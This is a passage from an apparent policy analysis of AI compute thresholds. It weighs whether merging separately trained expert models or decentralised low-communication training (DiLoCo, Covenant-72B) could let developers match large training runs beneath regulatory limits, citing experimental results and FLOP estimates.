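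Transformer doubts that developers would hide a frontier training run, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model while lying to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This is plausible for established companies, though less so for a hostile state. The argument also doesn't cover a developer who has no need to lie because every part of the system is lawfully below the threshold. Regulating that developer requires a rule that adds the parts together or judges the finished system by what it can do. Some versions of SB 1047 covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge", but it would at least let regulators assess the finished system instead of how each part was trained.

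### Whether anyone can or should control computing

In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that what people call AI is a set of applications built from the same chips, networks, data and software as the rest of the digital economy. These components are spread around the world and have many other uses. He concludes that controlling AI as such would mean controlling the entire digital ecosystem, which he considers neither realistic nor desirable. He thinks governments should instead address particular applications and the problems they cause.

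Even if compute controls were feasible, they could concentrate power. If people need permission to use large amounts of computing, whoever grants it decides who can build advanced AI. Kembery warns that excessive regulation could entrench the values of some actors at the expense of others and damage liberal democracy. Toth and Oprisa think power is already too concentrated, since whoever owns the largest clusters controls frontier AI. A licensing system whose requirements only those owners could meet would make their position more secure.

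Supporters of compute controls can reply to Mueller that they don't need to control computing in general, because most of the world's computers cannot train a frontier model in any reasonable time. Sastry and colleagues list leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone as one possible guardrail against the risks of compute governance. How well this reply works depends on the rule. A law that makes a few dozen companies report their largest training runs would barely affect the digital ecosystem. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which would require monitoring of even small clusters of AI chips, comes much closer to the regime Mueller describes.

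Whether compute controls concentrate power also depends on the rule. A high threshold for testing favours small companies over large ones, if Transformer is right. Governments could also use compute controls to counter concentration. Tomašev and colleagues propose taxing excessive or dangerous accumulation of compute. But a cap with licences for large training runs gives somebody the power to refuse a licence, and courts and legislatures can limit that power without removing it.

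Controls may also speed up the changes that weaken them. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives developers one more reason to find methods that use less compute. Startups, academics and Chinese companies cut off from the best chips already have strong reasons to do so. The extra incentive from a filter is probably small, because the cost of computing usually matters more than that of reports and tests. It would be much larger under a cap, since a developer at the limit could build a better model only by using compute more efficiently.

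Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that if researchers discovered a learning method like the brain's, human-level AI might need very little compute, perhaps no more than consumer chips can supply. The human brain learns from far less text than a language model and runs on about 20 watts. If consumer chips were enough, no practical compute threshold could separate dangerous training from everyday computing.

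Nobody has found such a method, and the brain's low power consumption doesn't prove that conventional chips could do the same work as efficiently. A government can reasonably supervise the methods that exist while watching for others. Byrnes's argument matters most for a cap meant to last decades, because researchers would have that long to find the method. Such a cap might suddenly stop working without the research restrictions that Barnett expects a long ban to need.

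### The questions that divide the sides

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the European threshold: that training compute can be reliably measured or reported, that the threshold separates higher-risk models from lower-risk ones, and that it will stay useful as the field advances. Whether these assumptions hold, and whether a cap could work at all, depends on the answers to six questions.

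1. Can separately trained parts equal a model trained as a whole? If they can, a rule that looks at each training run alone will miss powerful models. If joining the parts loses too much performance, large runs remain necessary.

2. Can developers scatter one training run over many small sites? If they can, regulators who look for large clusters will miss large runs.

3. Can running time replace training? *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computation at run time might make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But the gains can level off: a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Adding inference to the legal count is awkward too, because the total would then depend on how people use the model. Composed systems raise the same problem when several models share a long task.

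4. How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall? The answer determines how long any fixed threshold or cap stays meaningful. Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the raw FLOP count for better algorithms, but regulators would need a trustworthy estimate of the improvement.

5. How should rules count compute when a model or system has several parts? Cohere points out that adding up every component may exaggerate the risk, while counting each one separately may miss what they can do together. Its example is a mixture of experts, which it describes as a combination of independently trained models. That is wrong for a model like DeepSeek-V3, but the dilemma is real for separately trained experts and for chains of models.

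6. Can governments control the chips? Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. One estimate he cites for on-chip controls is 18 months to four years of development, followed by another four years before enough chips have them. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to impose them.

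## Whether separately trained parts can replace one large training run

When a training budget is split among ten models, each is clearly worse than one model trained with the whole budget. Separate parts can therefore replace a large run only if combining them makes up the difference. In small experiments, combined "experts", which are models trained separately on different subjects, have matched or slightly beaten one model trained on the same subjects with similar compute. But the experts usually start as copies of a shared model, whose training uses half or more of the total compute, and most of their gains are in the subjects they trained on. The largest experiment described below used about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold.

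### How developers make and join separate experts

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. One developer trains a starting model, which researchers call the seed, on a broad mix of text.
2. Each participant takes a copy of the seed.
3. Each participant continues training their copy on different data, such as computer code or court opinions, without exchanging anything with the others.
4. Someone joins the finished experts.

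The simplest way to join them is to merge their weights. For k experts with parameters θ₁ to θₖ, the merged model has the parameters

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ

where the w's are fractions that add up to one. The merged model is the same size as a single expert and costs no more to run.

Another option is to keep all the experts, run the text through each of them and average their predictions. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, weight each expert by how well it has predicted the text so far:

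P(next token) = sum over experts of P(next token according to expert i) × P(expert i fits the text so far)

On a page of case law, a legal expert soon gets most of the weight. However, every expert has to process every token unless the developer drops experts with little weight.

A developer can also train a router to choose which experts to use. The router may choose between whole models, or between the experts' sub-networks inside each layer of a combined model. In the second case, the combined model has the same form as an ordinary mixture of experts.

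In an ordinary mixture of experts such as DeepSeek-V3, each token's error adjusts the router, the experts that processed the token and the attention layers they share, so all the parts adapt to one another throughout training. These experts don't necessarily specialise in recognisable subjects, and *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) notes that such specialisation does not seem to emerge by itself. Separately trained experts do specialise by subject, but their training doesn't prepare them to work together.

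The seed partly makes up for this, and merging weights depends on it. Two networks can store the same knowledge in different places, so averaging them position by position can destroy it. When Li and colleagues averaged experts that had no seed, they got perplexities in the thousands, compared with around 20 for ordinary models of the same size. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the model predicts text about as well as a random choice among 20 tokens would.

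### Joined experts against a model trained as a whole

Li and colleagues trained eight experts on eight kinds of text and compared them with a dense model the size of one expert. Both had the same budget of training updates, and half of the experts' budget went into the seed model they all started from. At the largest size, 1.3 billion parameters, the dense model had a perplexity of 14.2 on the eight kinds of text used in training and 18.4 on eight others. Averaging the experts' outputs lowered these figures to 13.0 and 16.3. The gain extended to unfamiliar text, but the experts had 10.4 billion parameters in total.

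When Li and colleagues divided the same text at random instead of by subject, the gain disappeared. Perplexity (lower is better) across all 16 kinds of text was 18.9 with the random split, compared with 16.3 for the dense model and 14.6 for the subject experts. The gain therefore depends on the text dividing into distinct subjects, not just on running more parameters. It is hard to say which subject a general skill such as multi-step reasoning would belong to.

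They also trained experts with no seed at all and averaged their outputs. At 1.3 billion parameters, these experts reached 15.6 across all the text, still better than the dense model. On the unfamiliar text alone, they beat the dense model at two of the four sizes tested, tied at one and lost at one. This is the closest test here of independent models, and it suggests that a shared seed helps but isn't necessary when the developer keeps every expert and averages their outputs.

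In *Branch-Train-Merge*, a larger collection of 64 experts with 350 million parameters each performed about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, while using 2,565 GPU-hours instead of 6,144. Much of this reduction may come from chips spending less time waiting for one another, which lowers GPU-hours but not FLOP. In the eight-expert comparison, separate training completed 33% more updates per second at the largest size. A later study, summarised in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024), found that the best number of experts grows with data and compute. That trend favours separate training if it continues at much larger scales.

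Sukhbaatar and colleagues, at Meta, started from a stronger model, Llama-2 7B, already trained on 2 trillion tokens. They trained one copy on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then combined the feedforward layers of these three copies and the original model as separate experts in a mixture of experts, and averaged the remaining weights. Finally, they trained the whole combination on another 80 billion tokens so that the router could learn to assign tokens to experts.

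| Model | Training after the seed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, the seed | none | 40.7 |
| Separate experts with averaged outputs | separate only | 43.4 |
| One dense model | all subjects together | 44.5 |
| Mixture of experts, same GPU-days | all parts together | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | separate, then together | 47.9 |

Without a final stage of joint training, the separately trained experts did worse than one dense model trained on the same subjects. With that stage, they beat the dense model by 3.4 points, but they beat a mixture of experts trained together by only 0.6 points. That mixture started from four identical copies of the seed model's feedforward layers, so its parts were never trained separately.

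Even the 0.6-point difference may come from how the comparison matched compute. Sukhbaatar and colleagues matched GPU-days, and they say their mixture-of-experts software was not optimised, which slowed the jointly trained baseline more than Branch-Train-MiX. Applying the six-FLOP formula to the active parameters and token counts gives about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Branch-Train-MiX after the seed model and 1.7 × 10^22 for the baseline. In FLOP, the unit that laws use, Branch-Train-MiX took about 40% more compute for a nearly identical score.

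The separate training also improved some abilities far more than others. Branch-Train-MiX raised the seed model's average mathematics score from 8.6 to 27.4 and its code score from 16.8 to 34.0. On common-sense reasoning, which no expert had specialised in, the score rose only from 63.3 to 63.5, while the larger Llama-2 13B scored 66.1. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, rose from 46.1 to 52.5, but the mathematics expert alone had reached 52.0, perhaps because the exam includes a lot of mathematics.

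The experts lost some of their general knowledge as they specialised. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the seed scored 58.5, while the mathematics expert scored 37.1 and the code expert 29.9. Some of the improvement from joining the experts therefore comes from recovering abilities that the seed already had.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a version for organisations that want to contribute to a model without pooling their data. The seed model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then trains a copy on another 50 billion tokens. A model that joined copies trained on four datasets, without further training of the router, scored an average of 46.7 over 24 tasks. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used twice the FLOP. Some of the 4.8-point gap must come from the extra compute, so the comparison doesn't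 isolate the effect of training the parts separately.

Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, matched the training more closely. He trained specialists in code, science and fiction for 2,000 steps each and compared the joined model with a single model trained for 6,000 steps on all three. Both started from the same early snapshot of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The joined model's loss was 2.218 against the single model's 2.229 at 410 million parameters, and 2.090 against 2.097 at 1 billion. The two models performed about equally, with differences of 0.3 to 0.5%, but the joined model runs all three specialists on every token.

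The results by subject explain the tie. At 410 million parameters, the joined model had exactly the same loss on code, science and fiction as the specialist in each subject, because the router had learned to recognise the subject and send the text to the right specialist. The single model did worse than the specialists on code and science but better on fiction (a loss of 2.083 against 2.219), which Kumaresan attributes to training across subjects. Joining put all three specialists in one model but did not improve on any specialist's performance in its own subject.

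Training the parts separately for longer can make the joined model worse. In Kumaresan's tests at 410 million parameters, the joined model improved on the seed by 17.7% after 5,000 steps of separate training but by only 14.7% after 20,000. Freezing the first four layers, which kept them identical across the specialists, limited the decline, and the improvement at 20,000 steps was 17.0%. These runs are very small, but they suggest that specialists diverge as separate training continues, and specialists trained for months would have much more time to do so.

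### What merging weights loses

A joined system that keeps every expert takes a lot of storage and often a lot of compute to run. A developer would prefer to merge the experts into one ordinary model, but merging gives clearly worse results.

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, an equal average of the eight largest experts' parameters had a perplexity of 18.0 on the training subjects, compared with 14.2 for the dense model. Weighting each expert by how well it fit a sample of the target text lowered this to 13.4, close to the 13.0 from averaging outputs, but it requires a different average for each kind of text. Kumaresan's equal average of three specialists had 3.4% more loss than the best single specialist, while the version with a trained router had 7.7% less.

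Merging methods have become more sophisticated since then, but papers from 2026 still report substantial losses. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes these losses to fully specialised experts drifting into incompatible regions of weight space. It proposes training each expert on a mixture of all the objectives, weighted towards one of them. That should keep the experts compatible, but it makes them less separate because every participant has to train on all the objectives.

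*Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) tries to repair a model after merging. The method measures how far the merged model has fallen behind each expert and restores a limited number of that expert's changes. When applied to seven kinds of merge, it raised an average score by 15% without further training. This useful gain also means that the original merges had left at least that much of the experts' ability unused.

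*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a small model that chooses among options. The best standard merge of four specialists preserved 64% of the gains from their extra training. One model trained on all the same data achieved about 120% of those gains, because it could learn from every specialist's examples. Averaging the specialists' predictions also fell short of joint training. These results provide little evidence about frontier language models, because the model was so small and was trained on 5,544 examples. But joint training is the right baseline, and many papers compare a merge only with other merges.

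These results agree with Erben and colleagues, who write that when a developer merges two independently trained models, their compute may add up but their capabilities will not rise in proportion, and that the returns from merging generally diminish. A regulator who adds up the compute is therefore more likely to overstate than understate what the merged model can do.

In BlockTrain, a method by Toth and Oprisa, each worker trains a different group of layers of one model, so there are no separate experts to merge. On Wikipedia text, a three-block model reached a loss of 1.359, against about 1.32 for a model trained end to end. These losses are per byte, and a typical token is about four bytes long, so the gap of 0.04 is equivalent to about 0.16 per token. In short runs with the total number of layers fixed at 12, dividing the model more finely raised the loss from 2.196 with three blocks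 to 2.728 with twelve.

### How much of the training was really separate

The experiments look less like a replacement for a large training run when the total compute includes training the seed model. The table gives approximate figures for each study's largest comparison with a jointly trained model.

| Study | Total training compute | Share spent on the seed | Distance below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
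| Li and colleagues, eight experts | at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 50% | more than 3,000 times |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 77% | about 100 times |
| *FlexOlmo*, four datasets | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | roughly 85% | about 200 times |
| Kumaresan, 1 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 99.9% | about 80,000 times |

The figure for Li and colleagues is an upper limit because it assumes their chips ran at full speed throughout. The other figures use the six-FLOP formula. Kumaresan's specialists trained on only about 8 million tokens each, while their Pythia seed had trained on some 21 billion. His experiment is good evidence about splitting up the last thousandth of a training run, but it can't show whether developers could split up the rest.

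Li and colleagues varied the share of compute spent on the seed model. Averaging outputs worked best when 40 to 60% went to the seed, though 10% was enough for a strong gain over the dense model. Merging weights, which produces the joined system that takes the least compute to run, worked best with a larger shared run, at about 60 to 70% of the compute.

Developers can avoid this cost by downloading a good open model to use as the seed. Meta's release of Llama-2 made the Branch-Train-MiX recipe available to anyone with enough chips to train the experts. But somebody still had to train the seed, in one large run that a regulator could have seen. Separate experts can extend what an existing model does without another large run, so regulators have reason to pay attention to the release of strong open models. Separate experts would undermine a limit on training more seriously if developers could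 keep building stronger systems from seeds that stayed below the limit.

### Ten models at 10^25 FLOP against one at 10^26

Erben and colleagues ask how to treat a mixture of experts that a developer builds from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. They see no evidence that combining the models gives an advantage in compute, and compare the result to an ensemble, which uses abilities its members already have. They argue by analogy because nobody in the studies above has joined models anywhere near that size. The corrected scaling law gives some idea of what the joined model would have to achieve.

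With compute split optimally between model size and data, a run of 10^25 FLOP trains about 310 billion parameters on 5.3 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^26 FLOP trains about 1 trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.914 for each of the ten smaller models and 1.882 for the larger one, so joining the ten must lower the loss by 0.032 to match it. Slightly more than half of this gap arises because each smaller model has fewer parameters, and the rest because each was trained on less text.

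That gap looks tiny, but it stands for the whole benefit of a tenfold increase in compute. The same formula shows how large a single run would be needed to match a partial recovery:

| Share of the gap recovered | Loss | Single run with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.914 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| A quarter | 1.906 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Half | 1.898 | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Three quarters | 1.890 | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
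| All | 1.882 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

A method that recovers half of the gap uses ten times the compute to get the benefit of less than three times as much. This is fairly reassuring for a regulator, who could compensate by lowering the limit by a factor of three. A method that recovered nearly all of the gap would require lowering the limit by a factor of ten, or by more if developers joined more than ten models.

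Merging weights could not close the whole gap even if it worked perfectly, because the merged model would still have only 310 billion parameters. If it gained as much from the ten models' combined 53 trillion tokens as it would from training on all of them itself, its predicted loss would be 1.888, equal to that of a single run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real merges fall well short of joint training on the same data, so the equivalent single run is probably much smaller.

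Keeping all ten models removes this ceiling, but running them all takes 3.1 trillion parameters per token, three times as many as the single large model. Using only the most suitable expert for each piece of text would take about a third as many parameters as the large model, but the user would then get the ability of only one 10^25 model on that text. The ten also need 53 trillion tokens of reasonably distinct text, more than three times what the single model needs and well above the 36 trillion in the largest training set mentioned so far. If the developer has to reuse text, the experts become more alike and there is less to gain from joining them.

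If the ten models share a seed, they contain less separate compute than the arithmetic so far suggests. Suppose a rule limits each expert to 10^25 FLOP, including the seed. If the developer uses half of the project's total compute on the seed, which worked best for Li and colleagues, the seed can use at most 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP and each expert can add only 9.1 × 10^23. The project then totals 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so even perfectly joined experts could not match a 10^26 FLOP run. With a tenth of the total on the seed, the project could reach 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer therefore has to choose between experts that fit together well and experts that contain a lot of separate training.

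The scaling law is also limited because it predicts average loss on a broad mix of text, rather than performance on one subject. An expert trained only on chemistry may well match a much larger general model on chemistry. *Branch-Train-Merge* beat its dense baseline largely through this kind of specialisation. If the danger lies within one subject, the specialist is dangerous on its own, and a compute threshold misses it for the reasons Hooker gives. Joining experts matters most for tasks that draw on several subjects at once. A router that sends each passage to the best specialist, as Kumaresan's does, has no obvious way to combine knowledge from two of them.

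On present evidence, ten joined models would probably be better than any one of them, but probably worse than a single model trained with all their compute, except on work that falls neatly within their subjects. Small-scale experiments support the first claim well. The second depends on extrapolating over at least two orders of magnitude, and a better method of joining models could overturn it.

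### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing test would fix the total FLOP, including the seed, the experts, the router and any joint training afterwards. It would compare a single mixture of experts trained with that total, since a dense baseline is too easy to beat, against a model built from ten separately trained experts. The second model would be tested with the seed taking none, a tenth or half of the total. Both models would be trained from the same pool of text and have the same compute at run time.

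The researchers would repeat this at totals of 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. At each size, they would estimate the compute a single run needs to match the joined model and divide it by the compute used for one expert, including its seed. With ten fully separate experts, this multiple should be between one and ten. Its trend matters more than any single value. If it stayed near two as the runs grew, powerful models would still need large runs, but if it climbed towards ten, limits on individual runs would fail.

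Besides average loss, the tests should cover subjects that no expert trained on and problems that need knowledge from two experts in the same answer. Researchers should also report results with and without joint training at the end. In Branch-Train-MiX, that stage used about 5% of all the compute, including the seed model's training, but the joined model did worse than the dense model without it and better with it. If large joined models need the same share, the final stage for a system totalling 10^26 FLOP would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a large run that a regulator could look for.

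Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, so each run of 10^24 would cost about $700,000. One single model and three versions of the joined model would cost less than $3 million, and the three smaller sizes together would add about a tenth of that, which is modest by industry standards. Testing the actual case, ten models at 10^25 against one at 10^26, would cost about $140 million, so regulators will probably have to rely on the trend from the smaller runs.

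## Whether one training run can be spread over many small sites

A developer who can't match a large run by joining separate models could instead divide the training of one model between sites, which avoids the problem of experts that were never trained to work together. The obstacle is communication, because chips in ordinary training exchange enormous amounts of data. In Google's experiments with two to eight copies of a model, methods that cut this traffic a hundredfold or more reduced quality little or not at all. Outside Google, a changing group of about 20 participants trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. The largest known runs in data centres are about a thousand times larger than that one.

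### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually speed up training with data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. At every step, each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to adjust each parameter. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment. No group can finish the step until the average arrives, so a slow link between groups leaves chips idle.

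Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how fast the links between sites must be to keep chips computing 95% of the time. With ordinary training, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 222 gigabits per second, Llama 3.1 405B needs 324, and DeepSeek-V3 needs 687. DeepSeek-V3 needs the most because it is a mixture of experts, which has to send updates for all its parameters but computes with only a few of them for each token. Home broadband usually carries less than 1 gigabit per second.

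Developers have had good reasons to look for an alternative to training at a single site. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. Avoiding regulation isn't the main reason developers are looking.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

The best-known alternative is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

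1. Every site starts with the same shared parameters, θ_shared.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own portion of the text for H steps, without contacting the others. H is typically between 30 and 500.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and sends out the difference.
4. The sites average these differences. With M sites, the average is Δ = (1/M) × sum over sites of (θ_shared − θ_site).
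5. An "outer optimiser" uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

The simplest outer optimiser would replace the shared parameters with the average of the sites' copies. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, and this gave better results.

DiLoCo differs from merging separately trained experts because the sites average their copies of the model hundreds of times during training, before the copies can drift far apart. If the sites averaged them only once, at the end, DiLoCo would be the same as model merging. In the 2023 experiments, giving each site a different kind of text made almost no difference to the final quality.

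Those experiments used small models, with 60 to 400 million parameters. With eight sites exchanging updates every 500 steps, a model of 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same compute and number of steps reached 15.30. It did better, at 14.72, when the same compute was divided into eight times as many smaller steps, but this took eight times as long. Using 64 sites instead of eight took eight times the compute and lowered perplexity only to 14.96, perhaps because a model that small had little left to learn.

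The original method still sent the whole model's changes in one burst while the chips waited. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes. The sites exchange a few layers at a time, they keep training while the data travels, and they send each number in 4 bits. To measure the savings, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens with each method:

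| | Ordinary training | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged between sites | 4,418 terabytes | 11 terabytes |
| Estimated time with unlimited bandwidth | 6.75 hours | 6.75 hours |
| Estimated time over a link of 1 gigabit per second | 1,097 hours | 8.75 hours |
| Final loss | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The traffic fell by a factor of 400. Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step accounts for a factor of 100, and using 4 bits per number instead of 16 would account for the remaining factor of four. The two models scored about the same on two of three benchmarks, but Streaming DiLoCo did about two points worse on the third.

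The method is harder to reproduce than these results suggest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reimplemented only the part that lets chips train while data travels, after checking the details with the Streaming DiLoCo team. At 1.5 billion parameters, training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with the settings from the original paper. Exchanging a few layers at a time seems to keep the full method stable.

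### What each extra site costs

Charles and colleagues provide the best measurements of how quality changes with the number of sites. They trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, both with ordinary training and with DiLoCo, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each DiLoCo copy of the model stands for one site. The table gives DiLoCo's loss minus the loss from ordinary training, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

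| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Small differences in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. According to the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to their ordinary runs, the eight-site model, with its 1.1% higher loss, was only as good as an ordinary model trained with 80% of the compute. The equivalent figure is 45% for the smallest model with eight sites and 94% for the 10-billion-parameter model with four.

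Training across two sites did slightly better than ordinary training at the larger model sizes, but spreading out the training didn't cause the improvement. At 10 billion parameters, a single site using DiLoCo's outer optimiser reached the same loss as two sites. A developer with one big cluster can therefore get the same benefit.

Charles and colleagues emphasise that the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training narrows as models grow, and up to 2.4 billion parameters it clearly does. The evidence above that size is mixed. The curves they fitted separately to ordinary training and to training on four sites cross at roughly 4 billion parameters, so four sites should have been ahead at 10 billion, but they were still 0.3% behind, the same as at 2.4 billion. This may be because the larger runs used predicted settings instead of carefully tuned ones. A formula fitted to all the smaller DiLoCo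 runs together implies that each doubling of the number of sites raises loss by about 0.8%. They tested no more than eight sites, and Douillard, Donchev and colleagues had already said that how to use more sites efficiently was the question that most needed work.

In earlier versions of DiLoCo, every site had to wait for the slowest one, and a breakdown at one site could stop them all. The most recent version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), lets each group of chips train at its own pace. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more text, and sends back the combined result. A group that drops out can catch up later.

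Researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens while simulating the breakdowns expected among 1.2 million chips. With the chips divided into eight groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue without broken machines. Average scores on text benchmarks were almost identical, at 69.8 and 69.7. The method also matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and it worked with two types of Google chip running at different speeds. These results give the largest companies a reason to adopt low-communication training even inside a single data centre, since breakdowns become more frequent as clusters grow.

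### The largest runs over the internet

Google ran its experiments on its own hardware. Other groups have trained models over the public internet, where connections are slower and participants come and go. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first such model with 10 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one and compares both with models trained in data centres. The compute figures below come from the six-FLOP formula, and MMLU is the broad academic exam used in some of the merging experiments.

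| Model | Training | Compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | internet | 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | data centre | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 41.7 |
| Consilience 40B | internet | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1 |
| K2 (65B) | data centre | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | data centre | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6 |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. The groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent more than eight minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 82% of the time. Consilience used a different method, and the version that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test.

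Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the approach works beyond Google. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of nearly 17, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s, so these were professional servers, not home computers. In DiLoCo and its relatives, every site normally has to hold a complete copy of the model and the optimiser's records, which takes almost 900 gigabytes of memory for a model this size.

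The participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, which kept the chips computing 94.5% of the time. They sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded each to 2 bits, and added whatever they had left out to the next round. They also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so in total they sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had exchanged every change at full precision at every step.

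The finished model did slightly better than K2 and Llama-2 70B on MMLU and worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6, compared with 82.9 and 84.3). Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in their data and training recipes. Llama-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 is a modest achievement. The comparison shows that a training run over the internet can produce a competent model, but not how much better the same data and compute would have done in one cluster.

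Lidin and colleagues called their run the largest of its kind as of March 2026. It would have to be 21 times larger to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the largest known centralised runs, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, are about a thousand times larger. The batch sizes and round times they report imply about 80 days of uninterrupted training. At that rate, the same network would need more than four years to reach the European threshold.

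Whether the gap closes depends on how many chips such projects can attract. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI estimates that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold per year and considers it technically feasible at frontier scale. But it thinks these projects are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade.

The two main runs suggest slower growth than Epoch AI's rate. Compute rose eightfold in the 15 months between the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold per year, though two runs are a weak basis for a trend. If frontier compute keeps doubling every six months, as it did until 2023, it grows fourfold per year, and internet runs would take decades to catch up. Fixed thresholds are much closer than the frontier. Internet runs would cross 10^25 FLOP about one year from now at Epoch AI's rate, or about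 two years from now at the slower rate.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, may be easier to spread out than the earlier, main stage of training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) argues that it suits scattered hardware because the participants don't have to work in step, and reports using it to train a model with 32 billion parameters on a network open to anyone. In a later benchmark comparison, the trained model seemed to perform worse than the one it started from, though reinforcement learning in general may be the cause. If the approach matures, developers could move a growing share of training out of large clusters, but they would still need one for the main stage.

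### What regulators lose and what they keep

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that oversight has relied on developers concentrating training in a few large data centres. They distinguish two developments that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several of its own sites. In decentralised training, many parties contribute hardware and no central body is in charge.

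Distributed training does little to hide large companies. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and neither company became harder to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw around 800 megawatts, more than twice as much as xAI's 350-megawatt data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI also expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread a run this widely.

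Decentralised training is a bigger problem for regulators because each site can be small and nobody may be responsible for the whole. Kryś and colleagues worry particularly that a model could be hard to shut down. A government can normally go to the owner of the large cluster that serves a popular model. If the participants in a network coordinate directly with one another, there might be no equivalent owner to contact, either during training or afterwards.

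No project had gone that far when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and Covenant-72B didn't either. A validator chose which contributions to accept in each round, and participants exchanged updates through one company's storage service. The project also worked in public and published its results, so a government that wanted to regulate it could easily have found it but might have struggled to decide which participant owed the legal duties.

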